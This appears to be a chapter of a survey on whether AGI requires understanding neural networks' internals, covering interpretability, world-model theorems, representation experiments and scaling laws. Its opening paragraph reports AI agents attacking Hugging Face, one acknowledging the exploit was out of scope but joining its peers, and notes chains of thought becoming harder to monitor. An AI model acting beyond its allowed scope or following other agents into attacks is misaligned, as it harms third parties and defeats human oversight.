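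Later events have supported Nanda's interest in written reasoning but have also shown its limits. After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, investigators could read one agent's remark that the exploit was "outside intended scope" but that its peers were doing it. But by December, Lindsey was warning that such reasoning might become less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI had found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. These changes make tools that read a model's internals more valuable, even if the tools have not become more reliable.

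Nanda has kept working on such tools but expects less from them. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with him on the 80,000 Hours podcast, said that the field's most ambitious vision was "probably dead". In the interview, Nanda called himself a convert to probes, simple detectors that researchers train to recognise one property in a model's activations. His team at Google DeepMind also moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems, as he and his colleagues explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

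Nanda makes one large exception to his pessimism. He says he cannot predict what would happen if many AGIs worked on interpretability, and he thinks they could well do so before superintelligence. AGI would then come first and help people understand AI afterwards, the reverse of the order that "prerequisite" implies.

Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, and the writer Laura Hiscott go further in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), arguing that researchers should assume the mechanistic approach will not work. They think neural networks are complex systems, like the weather, and point out that meteorologists do not track individual molecules.

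They also argue from compression. The weights of a leading model fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person could hold in mind might take up less than a kilobyte, a billionth of the size or less. They say that if such a short description captured what the model does, developers could probably have built a far smaller model. A summary would also leave out rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

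This is a persuasive argument that no complete explanation would fit on one page, but a much weaker argument that particular questions can't be answered. Whether a model knows it is being tested might have a short answer even if nobody could summarise the whole model, just as a doctor can find a fracture without describing every cell in the leg. An explanation can also be useful when it is far too long for one person to remember, like the source code of an operating system.

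The failures of interpretability methods are harder to dismiss. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a network's decision, barely changed when researchers replaced some of the network's layers with random values. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to one kind of sentence, but the pattern disappeared on a different dataset. DeepMind researchers spent months finding the parts of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, that performed one task, but those parts worked less well when the task's format changed slightly. Sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' requests.

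Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that the returns from interpretability have been "roughly nonexistent". But they also recommend representation engineering, which Hendrycks helped to develop. This method finds patterns of activity across many neurons and then strengthens or suppresses them. It is a form of interpretability in the broad sense, so their argument is about the level at which people should study a network.

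Eric Ho, the head of Goodfire, gives the opposite reply to the argument from complexity in *On Optimism for Interpretability*. He points out that biologists have learned a great deal about complex systems despite poor measurements, whereas researchers can record every activation in a neural network and repeat any experiment. He estimated that fewer than 150 people worldwide worked on interpretability full-time, so the field's record may partly reflect how little effort had gone into it. His point is fair, but recording every activation does not guarantee that the activations have a simple meaning.

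If Hendrycks and Hiscott are right, developers can make systems safer without knowing in detail how they work, so the safety reading is wrong unless "understanding" means something much looser. If Nanda is right, the reading may be correct, but people might need an assurance that they can't get. He sees three options for superintelligence: not building it, relying on earlier AI systems to find better safeguards, or going ahead without reliable ones.

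### Explanation as a legal or commercial condition

Even if understanding is needed only for safety, the lack of it could still become a barrier to AGI if governments, customers or developers refused to accept systems that nobody could explain. A ban on training such systems would make understanding a condition of building AGI wherever governments enforced it. If governments banned only deployment, a company could still build an AGI and keep it inside the laboratory, though it would have less revenue to pay for the work.

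The clearest existing example, mortgage lending, is narrow. Amodei wrote in 2025 that the law requires mortgage decisions to be explainable, which keeps opaque models out of that work. He also said companies avoid using AI in some financial and safety-critical settings because they cannot set firm limits on its errors. Ho thinks tracing how a model reached its answer may become key to deployment in fields such as medicine and finance. Losing customers in these fields could make unexplained models less profitable, but a developer that loses the mortgage business can still sell its model to programmers.

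In 2025, Amodei thought governments should not yet make an MRI for AI a general requirement, because the practice was so undeveloped that it was unclear what a law should specify. He preferred to make companies disclose their safety practices, including how they used interpretability. He later described three state laws that Anthropic had supported, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE and Illinois's SB 315, as transparency legislation. A company that can't explain its model can easily meet a duty to disclose by truthfully saying so.

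Anthropic's June 2026 proposal was stricter. Outside testers would assess the largest models for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and the government could block deployment of a model whose risks were unacceptable. Amodei compared this to aircraft regulation. A model that nobody could explain would pass if the testers judged its risks acceptable.

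Amodei went further in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlines five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. None of them would require explaining a model's internals. States could add such a requirement, because Amodei wants federal law to be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling" (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). He also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. If inspecting a model's internals became standard practice, a court might count failing to do so as a lack of reasonable care.

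Companies' own policies come a little closer. In 2025 Amodei expected that scans of models' internals would probably be a key part of how Anthropic tested and deployed its most capable models, but he did not promise to hold back a model that Anthropic could not explain. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, one goal it set itself in February 2026 was to match outside hackers at finding ways round its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. It met that goal in October by testing behaviour. OpenAI slowed its most advanced training after the Hugging Face attack, but it did so to strengthen security rather than to explain its models.

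Limits on the pace of development might therefore be the most likely reason that reaching AGI would require explaining models. Amodei wants outside evaluators to confirm that companies have taken enough time to align and safeguard their models, and he says keeping control of a model depends partly on how well people can look inside it. If models became so good at hiding their intentions that behavioural tests no longer satisfied the evaluators, a company might have to explain more of one model before it could build the next. But Amodei rejects a complete pause, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, and those states could build it without explaining how it works.

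## Whether useful internal structure forms without being designed

The four positions differ on the factual question of whether training produces internal structure that nobody designed but that the network can use on new problems. People who expect scaling to produce AGI think it generally does. If they are wrong, developers may have to find out what their networks have learned before they can fix it, as the practical reading implies.

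### Why a general agent must contain a world model

Some researchers have doubted that intelligent behaviour needs internal models. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, so a robot can respond directly to what it senses. Many later agents have no component for predicting the effects of their actions, and some handle a wide range of tasks.

Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent that copes well with enough changes to its surroundings must have learned what causes what. Suppose it rains on 30% of days and a barometer is right 90% of the time. An agent can predict rain by following the needle, whether the weather moves the needle or the needle somehow moves the weather. Then somebody starts spinning the needle at random, and the agent knows it. If the weather moves the needle, the agent should now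 ignore the needle and always predict a dry day, which will be right 70% of the time, compared with 50% for following the needle. If the needle moves the weather, the agent should keep following it. An agent that makes the best choice after every such change must therefore know which causes which.

In the proof, an observer changes the agent's surroundings in many ways, notes where the agent's decision switches, and works out a model of the causes from those points. If the agent falls slightly short of the best possible performance, the errors in the model are roughly proportional to the shortfall. The result covers only tasks, such as classifying an image, in which the agent's decision does not change the situation it is judging.

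*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar theorem for agents that act over many steps. An agent that reliably achieves a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a world model, meaning the probability that each action in each state leads to each possible next state. An observer can recover these probabilities from the agent's choices without looking inside it.

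A machine with one button is enough to show how. Pressing the button turns on a green light with probability 0.7 and a red light otherwise, and the agent can then reset the machine. The observer does not know the 0.7, and proceeds as follows:

1. Give the agent a goal that it can satisfy in either of two ways. It can pull a left lever, press the button ten times and get at most k green lights. Or it can pull a right lever, press ten times and get more than k.
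2. See which lever it pulls. The agent has to commit itself before the first press, so a good agent will pull the lever for the likelier result.
3. Repeat this with k = 0, 1, 2 and so on, until the agent switches from the right lever to the left.
4. Divide the value of k at the switch by the number of presses.

| k | Chance of at most k green lights | Chance of more than k | Best lever |
|---|---|---|---|
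| 5 | 15% | 85% | Right |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | Right |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | Left |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | Left |

The best possible agent switches at k = 7, so the estimate is 7/10, or 0.7, which matches the true probability exactly. The exact match is partly luck, because the agent would also switch at 7 if the true probability were 0.73. With 100 presses, it would switch at 70 if the probability were 0.7 and at 73 if it were 0.73.

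The agent doesn't have to be very good. Suppose it is only guaranteed to achieve each goal at least half as often as the best possible agent. It might then switch anywhere from k = 6 to k = 8, which would give an estimate between 0.6 and 0.8. It could not switch at 5, because 15% is less than half of 85%.

The general limit on the error is

|estimate − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

where p is the true probability, δ is the largest share of the best possible success rate that the agent can lose, and n is the goal's depth, or number of sub-goals. Each press counts as two sub-goals and the lever as one, so ten presses make a depth of 21. With p at 0.7 and δ at 0.5, the error is at most √(0.42/10), or 0.20. For 100 presses, a depth of 201, it is at most √(0.42/100), or 0.065. An agent that can pursue very long goals must therefore have a very accurate model, even if it often fails.

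Agents that pursue only immediate results are exempt. They need to know which action is best, but not how likely it is to work. If every action had the same effects, for instance, all choices would be equally good, and an observer could learn nothing about the probabilities of those effects by watching the agent choose.

Richens and colleagues assumed that the environment has a finite number of states, that its rules never change, that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that it sees the whole state. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the theorem to agents that see only part of the state or choose partly at random. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, required good performance only on average, not on every goal.

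Richens and colleagues also tested the recovery procedure in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. With the deepest goals, the average error fell from 0.155 for agents trained on 500 steps of experience to 0.031 for agents trained on 10,000. The procedure worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals. But these agents were designed to learn an explicit world model from experience and use it for planning. The experiment therefore shows that an observer can recover a model from an agent's choices, but it doesn't show that an agent will form one without being designed to.

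The theorem is good evidence that a general system needs a certain structure, but it does not require the system's builders to understand that structure. Its conditions concern the environment and how well the agent performs, not how people trained the agent or what they knew. The theorem also does not guarantee that training will produce such an agent.

It also does not show that the structure would be tidy. An enormous table that listed the right action for every goal would "contain" a world model in this sense, because one could work out the probabilities from its entries. Richens and colleagues accept that an agent may not use its model to plan. The agent could also have the fractured representations that Kumar and colleagues worry about. Nayebi adds that no theorem of this kind can prove that an agent must tell apart situations that its goals never test.

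### Why data alone cannot identify the true factors

These theorems mostly take the states of the world as given, but a network that receives pixels has to learn what varies from one picture to the next. A "disentangled" representation gives each true factor of variation a separate part, much like the unified factored representations that Kumar and colleagues hope for. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that, without built-in assumptions, no method can reliably learn such a representation from unlabelled data.

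Imagine pictures of a disc that vary only in size and brightness. Measure each factor from its average, and suppose the two are independent and follow the same bell curve. Now define two other factors:

a = (size + brightness) / √2

b = (size − brightness) / √2

You can calculate size and brightness from a and b, and vice versa. The variables a and b are also independent and follow the same bell curve. Picking size and brightness separately would therefore produce the same pictures, equally often, as picking a and b separately.

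More pictures would not help tell the two worlds apart. A network that represented size and brightness separately would be disentangled in one world and entangled in the other, where raising a by 1 increases the disc's size and brightness by 0.71 each. Locatello and colleagues proved that any set of two or more independent factors with continuous values has infinitely many such alternatives, whether or not the factors follow a bell curve.

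The theorem is a weaker objection to scaling than it sounds, because it only rules out a method that works on all possible data without assumptions. Every real network's architecture and training favour some solutions over others. The result depends on whether these biases suit the actual world, and they might do so even if nobody chose them for that reason. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) makes this point, noting that some models may naturally learn the right factors.

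Other information can also favor one of several descriptions that fit the data equally well. A few labels would help, and so would a video in which the disc grew while its brightness stayed the same. An agent that found a dial for brightness alone would have good reason to treat brightness as a separate factor. Shai and colleagues' transformers separated five hidden processes without labels, but they learned from sequences in which each process followed its own rules over time. Such sequences are much more informative than unrelated pictures.

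Locatello and colleagues also trained 12,600 models to test what happens in practice. They used six methods on seven sets of images, with six settings and 50 random starting points for each. The settings and the random starting point seemed to matter more than the method, and they found no way to identify the well-disentangled models without labels. This supports Kumar and colleagues' worry that developers cannot recognise a good representation from its error alone. But Locatello and colleagues found no evidence that disentangled representations helped a system learn later tasks from fewer examples, one of the main reasons for wanting them.

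### The Othello board

In the game Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board and turning over the opponent's discs they trap. The legal moves depend on the colours of the discs already there. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer to predict the next move from lists of earlier moves, without giving it the board or the rules.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to read the contents of each square from the transformer's activations, and the probes mostly succeeded. When the researchers changed the activations to match a slightly different board, the transformer predicted moves that were legal on the altered board, which suggests it was using the information about the board rather than merely storing it.

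This is probably the clearest example of useful structure that nobody designed, and it existed before anyone knew how best to describe it. The simplest probes did poorly when used to classify discs as black or white. Neel Nanda and colleagues later found that the same kind of probe worked well when used to classify them as "mine" or "theirs", labels that swap at every turn.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether such a network would use the board to learn something new. They trained several kinds of network on 20 million games, and the networks' top choice was then a legal move about 90% of the time. They next created new tasks by assigning a random 0 or 1 to each board, trained the networks further on a few examples, and compared their answers for other games. A network that relies on the board should give the same answer for two games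 that reach the same board, and often different answers for games that reach different boards. They measured these two properties separately, with 1 as a perfect score on each.

| | Same board, same answer | Different boards, different answers |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer with no Othello training | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer trained on Othello | 0.70 | 0.62 |

Othello training did not improve the first score and made the second worse. The networks seemed to group together different boards that had the same legal moves. When Vafa and colleagues trained a network to draw the whole board, it often put discs in the wrong places but still got the legal moves right.

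This is consistent with Li's result, because a probe can recover the board from a network's activations even if the network doesn't rely on the board when it learns a new task. It is also what we would expect from Nayebi's limit, since predicting legal moves never requires the network to distinguish between two boards that allow the same moves.

### Planets without gravity

Vafa and colleagues' better-known experiment tested whether a network that learned to predict planets' orbits would also learn Isaac Newton's law of gravity. Johannes Kepler found in the 17th century that planets move in ellipses, which made it possible to predict their positions very accurately. Newton later explained the ellipses with his law, which also applied to many other problems.

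Researchers trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, about 20 billion tokens of data. It predicted positions in new solar systems with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, using 1% of the true forces in our own solar system as examples. It predicted the rest poorly.

Next they trained it on the size of the force in 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for the formula that best described its answers. Newton's law makes the force proportional to

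m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The search returned a different formula for each of five samples, and none was close to Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance at all. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities gave Newton's law every time.

The comparison is a little unfair to the transformer. Gravity pulls harder on a heavier planet, but the planet is also harder to move, so its mass has almost no effect on its path. The transformer therefore had very little evidence about mass, one of the quantities in the formula, while the comparison model received it directly. This lack of evidence does not explain why the transformer's law of gravity leaves out distance.

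In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) looked inside Vafa's network to find out what had gone wrong. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own random starting representation, so the network began training with no information that bin 3,500 was next to bin 3,501. By the end, it had only partly learned how the bins were arranged. The best linear prediction of position from the bins' representations had an R² of 0.86, and a circular orbit looked like four fuzzy clouds. Without an accurate measure of distance, the network was therefore unlikely to work out a force that depends on distance.

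More data would have helped, but slowly. In smaller experiments, Liu and colleagues found that when they doubled the number of bins, the network needed about 2.2 times as much data to learn an equally good map of space. Using far fewer bins helped much more, and giving the network plain numbers instead of bins removed the problem. Plain numbers let small errors build up from one prediction to the next, so Liu and colleagues also added noise to the training examples to make the network more robust. With these two changes, the network learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler had.

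Getting to Newton took a third change, which was to limit how far back the network could look. For short time steps,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

A transformer trained to predict orbits developed internal representations of Newton's forces when it had a short memory. To predict the next position from only the last two, a network has to calculate the acceleration, and therefore the effect of gravity, whereas with a long stretch of the orbit it can just continue the ellipse.

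Both sides can cite this result. Nobody had to program the law of gravity into the network, which supports the view that training can find such structure. But the network did not learn the law from 20 billion tokens of training until researchers changed its design, and they found the first fault by examining its representations. Liu and colleagues also knew the law in advance, and they limited the network's memory because Newton's law depends only on the recent past. In a field where nobody knows the law, developers would have to guess which assumptions to make, although they could try several and see which worked best on new problems.

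### Whether different networks find the same structure

If networks with different designs and data ended up with the same representations, the structure would probably come from the world rather than from their designers' choices. In 2024, Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung, Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology argued that models are converging on a shared representation of reality as they become more capable. They called this the "Platonic representation hypothesis". The name compares text and images to the shadows in Plato's cave, which are all the prisoners know of the world.

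Researchers can compare two networks by checking which inputs each one represents similarly, rather than unit by unit, because the fifth unit in one doesn't correspond to the fifth unit in the other. For example, they might take a captioned picture of a dog and find the ten pictures whose representations in a vision model are closest to that picture's, then the ten captions whose representations in a language model are closest to its caption's. If four of the ten captions belong to pictures in the first group, the score is 0.4.

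Quanta Magazine described how Huh compared five vision models with 11 language models on captioned pictures from Wikipedia. The models' similarity rose steadily as they became more powerful, but the highest score was only about 0.16 out of 1. Choosing ten neighbours at random from 1,000 pictures would give about 0.01, so the models agreed much more than by chance but still disagreed about most neighbours.

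*Are AI models escaping Plato's cave?* gives three reasons why models might converge on similar representations: task generality, model capacity and simplicity bias. Fewer representations will work for many tasks than for one. A larger network is more likely to find a representation that works well for all of them, and training tends to favour simple solutions. Nayebi's theorems give this some support. They show that if two agents perform almost perfectly on the same tasks and keep no unnecessary distinctions, they must divide up situations in the same way. Real models are far from meeting those conditions.

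Alexei Efros of the University of California, Berkeley, who advised three of the four authors, thinks they are wrong. He points out that a Wikipedia picture and its caption contain much of the same information by design, and that most of what people see is harder to put into words. He told Quanta that this is why people visit art museums instead of just looking through the catalogue. Christopher Wolfram of the University of Chicago, who has studied similarity between language models, warned that a more unusual dataset might give a different result. Isola replied that scientists look for what things have in common, so he finds the cases where models agree more interesting than those where they don't. That is a reasonable way to form a hypothesis, but a test of it also has to count the cases where models disagree.

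Later results have been mixed. In 2025, researchers found a way to translate one language model's representations of sentences into another's. In a 2026 study, seven leading models that predict the forces between atoms organised atoms' surroundings in very similar ways despite differences in design and data, according to Imperial College London's *Imperial study finds AI models share a common "language" for materials*. But tests of scientific models have found that similar representations can also be a bad sign. On structures similar to their training data, the best models have closely matching representations, while the weaker ones differ from one another. On very different structures, nearly all the models' representations are alike because they hold so little information. Similarity between models is therefore poor evidence that their representations are good, unless the models also perform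 well.

### Whether generalisation needs a compact representation

In *Emergent Generalization by Representation Learning in Artificial Neural Networks*, Rajpal and Goodman (2026) tested whether a network generalises better if it has to compress its input. They used six systems whose state is just three numbers, such as the Lorenz attractor, a simple model of chaotic motion. They turned the three numbers into ten by a random rotation and added noise, which hid the simple structure. The network had to predict the next ten numbers. They trained it on three of the systems, then tested it on new rotations of those three and on the other three systems.

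The network had 500 units with fixed random connections, followed by an output layer. It fitted the training data but failed both tests. When Rajpal and Goodman added a trained bottleneck layer before the output, it did well on both. The activity in the new layer was mostly three-dimensional and closely matched the hidden states of the systems, although nobody had specified that there were three numbers to find.

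It is less clear that compression was the reason. The network did best when the bottleneck was ten units wide. The output has only ten numbers, so a ten-unit layer doesn't block any information the output could have used. The bottleneck was also the only part that Rajpal and Goodman trained by backpropagation, so perhaps the network improved because it could now learn a representation at all, rather than because the layer was narrow. In their abstract, they call the bottleneck necessary for generalisation in this task, but they leave open whether a network could generalise as well without a compressed representation. They also cite earlier work in which networks generalised without compressing their inputs.

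### How much of this applies to current models

The theorems still hold, but most of the experiments used small or old networks. Locatello and colleagues' image models date from 2018, and the Othello transformer from 2022. Huh's comparison used models from 2024 or earlier. The orbit network is from 2025, but it was about the size of GPT-2 and was trained only on orbits. A large language model's training data includes thousands of textbooks that explain gravity, so the model doesn't have to learn about it from a list of positions.

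Current models are trained to predict text and rewarded for finishing long tasks. The theorem of Richens and colleagues is therefore more relevant to them than to a network that only predicts the next Othello move. According to the theorem, a model that can achieve many different long goals in an environment must have learned a good deal about how that environment works. People who expect scaling to succeed can fairly claim that developers don't have to design this knowledge or know it is there.

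Their opponents can fairly claim that excellent predictions do not guarantee useful internal structure. The orbit network would have passed any test of its predictions, and only a new kind of task showed what it lacked. That task revealed the failure without anyone looking inside the network, though Liu and colleagues had to look inside to find out why it had failed.

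## Whether the results of training can be predicted without looking inside

Developers can usually afford to train their largest models only once, so they need to predict roughly what they will get. The better they can do this without examining a network's internals, the less they need to know about what it has learned. Their main tools are scaling laws, curves fitted to the results of many small training runs and extended to a large one.

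### A law for average error

Hoffmann's team at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models to find out how a developer should divide a fixed amount of computation between a bigger network and more text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted this formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training text. E is the error that even a perfect predictor would make, because text is never fully predictable. The next term is the extra error from the network's limited size, and the last is the extra error from limited training. A, B, α and β are constants that set the size of these two extra errors and how fast they shrink.

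The constants in the original paper were slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered much of the data from one of its charts and found a better fit. DeepMind's fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 had made the published formula worse. The corrected law is

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

The table applies it to two DeepMind models, Gopher and Chinchilla. The amount of computation is roughly 6 × N × D.

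| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens (D) | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Operations | 5.0 × 10^23 | 5.9 × 10^23 |
| Unavoidable error | 1.8172 | 1.8172 |
| Error from limited size | 0.0503 | 0.0815 |
| Error from limited training | 0.1321 | 0.0752 |
| Predicted loss | 1.9996 | 1.9739 |

DeepMind's language model Gopher was too big for the amount of text it was trained on. DeepMind predicted that a model a quarter of the size, trained on more text with similar computation, would perform better. It then trained that model, Chinchilla, which outperformed Gopher as predicted. The prediction did not require knowing what either model represented internally, and DeepMind did not know.

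Scaling laws can also mislead developers. A 2020 law from OpenAI implied that a developer with ten times the computation should make the model 5.5 times as large but use only 1.8 times as much text. Companies then built several models that were too large for their data. Hoffmann and colleagues say their findings differ from OpenAI's partly because OpenAI used the same training schedule for every model.

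*Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that even the newer form's forecasts get worse as the gap between the small runs and the large one widens. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a different formula that mostly extrapolates better.

A more basic limitation is that L is an average over all kinds of text. The predicted losses, 1.9996 for Gopher and 1.9739 for Chinchilla, correspond to the uncertainty of choosing among about 7.4 and 7.2 equally likely tokens. Despite this small difference, Chinchilla scored over 7 percentage points higher on MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects. Nobody could have predicted that gain from the formula, which has no term for any particular ability.

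### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent" abilities, which small models lack and larger ones have. Examples include multi-digit arithmetic and unscrambling words, according to *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models* (2026). On such tasks, models performed no better than chance up to a certain size, then improved rapidly. If dangerous abilities appear in the same way, testing smaller models might give a developer no warning.

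Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the jumps often came from the way researchers scored the tests. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If the tokens are independent, a model that gets each one right 60% of the time will answer correctly 0.6% of the time. At 80% per token, that rises to 11%, and at 95% to 60%. The model improves steadily, but its score stays near zero and then rises steeply. When Schaeffer and colleagues instead measured how far each answer was from the right one, the jump in GPT models' arithmetic disappeared. They also produced artificial jumps in vision models by choosing a harsher scoring method.

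The scoring method explains some of the sudden jumps in ability but not all. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of mechanistic interpretability, notes that researchers have also seen sharp transitions in continuous measures and in networks' internal representations during training. A jump that comes from the scoring can still matter in practice, since a program with one wrong line may not run. A smoother score also helps a forecaster only if somebody has already thought to test for the ability.

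### From loss to test scores

Developers have had some success in forecasting abilities they can test. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's performance on a set of programming problems from models trained with up to 1,000 times less computation, though performance on individual problems did not always improve with scale. Most later methods work in two steps, first predicting the loss or a similar measure from the amount of computation, and then the test score from that measure. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, argue that errors build up over the two steps. They predict the score directly:

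−log Q = A/C^α

Q is the share of questions the model gets right, adjusted for guessing, and C is the amount of computation. A and α are constants for each test. If α is 0.3, ten times as much computation halves the left side, which is the same as taking the square root of Q. A score of 40% would rise to 63%, and another tenfold increase in computation would take it to 80%.

On 12 tests, this formula predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times more computation, with an average error of about 2 percentage points. But Krajewski and colleagues fitted it only to models that scored at least 5 points above chance. It can therefore be used to forecast how an ability will grow once models show it, but not when an ability missing from all small models will first appear.

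Results on some tests are less predictable. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that as few as 39% of tasks improve reliably with scale. It also cites evidence that models trained on the same data have the same abilities if they have the same loss, even when nobody can predict those abilities. This suggests that loss is related to ability, but a developer still has to build a model with that loss to find out what it can do.

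*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network that predicts the results of training other networks. On 66 tasks, its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard curve. Developers can thus improve their forecasts without understanding either the network that makes the prediction or the one being trained.

### Whether the scaling hypothesis can be tested

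In *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* (2024), the philosophers Rushing and Gomez-Lavin distinguish a weak scaling hypothesis from a strong one. The weak hypothesis is that error falls along a power law as computation increases. This is easy to test, since the error might stop falling, but they find it uninteresting unless lower error brings new abilities. The strong hypothesis is that new cognitive abilities emerge unexpectedly as the error falls. They argue that no result could refute this, because it does not specify which abilities will emerge or when. If a larger model fails to reason better, supporters can still predict that an even larger one will.

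Rushing and Gomez-Lavin add that it is unclear how to measure a machine's cognitive abilities at all. IQ tests are informative about people because people who do well on one kind of reasoning task tend to do well on others. Language models' results do not show the same pattern, so a report that GPT-4 has an IQ of 150 means very little. They want researchers to publish exact predictions before training a model.

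Their argument works against anyone who says only that scale will bring surprises. It is weaker against scaling as developers practise it, because a forecast that a model will score 63% on a certain test can fail. The practical reading has the same problem as the strong hypothesis, since someone who says that present methods will stall, but not on which ability or by when, can't be proved wrong either. The disagreement would be easier to test if both sides named specific tests.

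### Tuning a large network on a small one

Forecasting the loss is of little use if the large run goes badly. Developers have to choose hyperparameters, which are settings that training does not adjust, such as the learning rate. Trying many of them on a huge model would take too much compute, and the best learning rate for a small network is usually wrong for a large one. In one set of networks, the best rate changed about tenfold as the width, or number of units per layer, increased from 256 to 8,192.

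*Tensor Programs V* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2022) explains why. Suppose a network has one hidden layer, each unit's activity is about 1, and a training step raises every output weight by 0.001. With 1,000 hidden units, the output rises by about 1,000 × 0.001, or 1. With 10,000 units, it rises by about 10, so a step that suits the narrow network is far too big for the wide one. Dividing the learning rate for the output weights by the width fixes this. The maximal update parametrization, or μP, adjusts every layer in a similar way, so that one step has about the same effect at any width. Developers can then tune a small model and copy its settings to a large one.

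Yang and colleagues tuned training settings on a model with 40 million parameters, then used them to train a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion. The large model got better results than OpenAI had published for that version. The tuning took 7% as much computation as training the large model. Some settings did not transfer from small models to large ones, including those that prevent a network from memorising its data.

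The theory behind μP has made training cheaper and more predictable. It concerns only the size of signals and updates, so it applies in the same way whatever a unit responds to. μP is therefore good evidence that understanding helps, but this is an understanding of general principles, not of what a network has learned.

The theory behind μP is also incomplete. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) covers only networks without nonlinear units, and *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) finds that μP works well even when its assumptions do not hold. In *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026), Zhou, Xing and colleagues trained models with 4 and 12 billion parameters, and those whose learning rate came from plain curve-fitting did consistently better than those that used μP.

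Larger models are also less sensitive to the choice of settings. When Lourie and colleagues tried random settings, 7.9% came close to the best result for models with 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% for models with 134 million. They had to try about 256 settings at each small size to find an accurate scaling law, which may be why many researchers have failed to find one.

### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

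Developers now also train language models by reinforcement learning, often on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, found that the share of problems solved follows an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the share the model solves at the start, A is the ceiling it would approach with unlimited computation, and C is the computation used so far. C_mid is the computation needed for half the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. If R₀ is 30%, A is 60%, B is 1 and C_mid is 10,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip), the model would solve 45% after 10,000 hours, 54% after 40,000 and 57% after 90,000.

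Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run and correctly predicted the next 50,000. They also found that different training methods have different ceilings. Computing the final layer at higher precision raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Developers can therefore use a curve to tell that a method will stall, which is consistent with the practical reading, but Khatri and colleagues raised the ceiling without examining any representations.

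These forecasts were for the kinds of problems the model had trained on. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, extended two runs to nearly twice the computation and found that forecasts held up well in mathematics but were less reliable in coding and planning. Training on the same mathematics problems also moved the performance of two models, Qwen and Gemma, in opposite directions on many other tasks. For general intelligence, the lack of forecasts for other tasks is a more serious gap than a few points of error on mathematics.

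The results of training are hard to predict partly because researchers disagree about what reinforcement learning does. It may teach a model new ways to reason, or make it use existing ones more often. Cheng and colleagues compared answers to 240 questions, with 16 attempts at each, and found that training reduced the average number of distinct strategies per question from 3.24 to 2.66. Yet 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that the original model had not used on that question. This does not settle the disagreement, because the original model might have used those strategies if given more attempts.

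If reinforcement learning mostly selects among abilities a model already has, measurements of the original model should predict the results fairly well. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that models that solve more problems within several attempts before reinforcement learning also do so afterwards. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) finds that pretraining loss predicts performance after reinforcement learning better than it predicts performance just beforehand.

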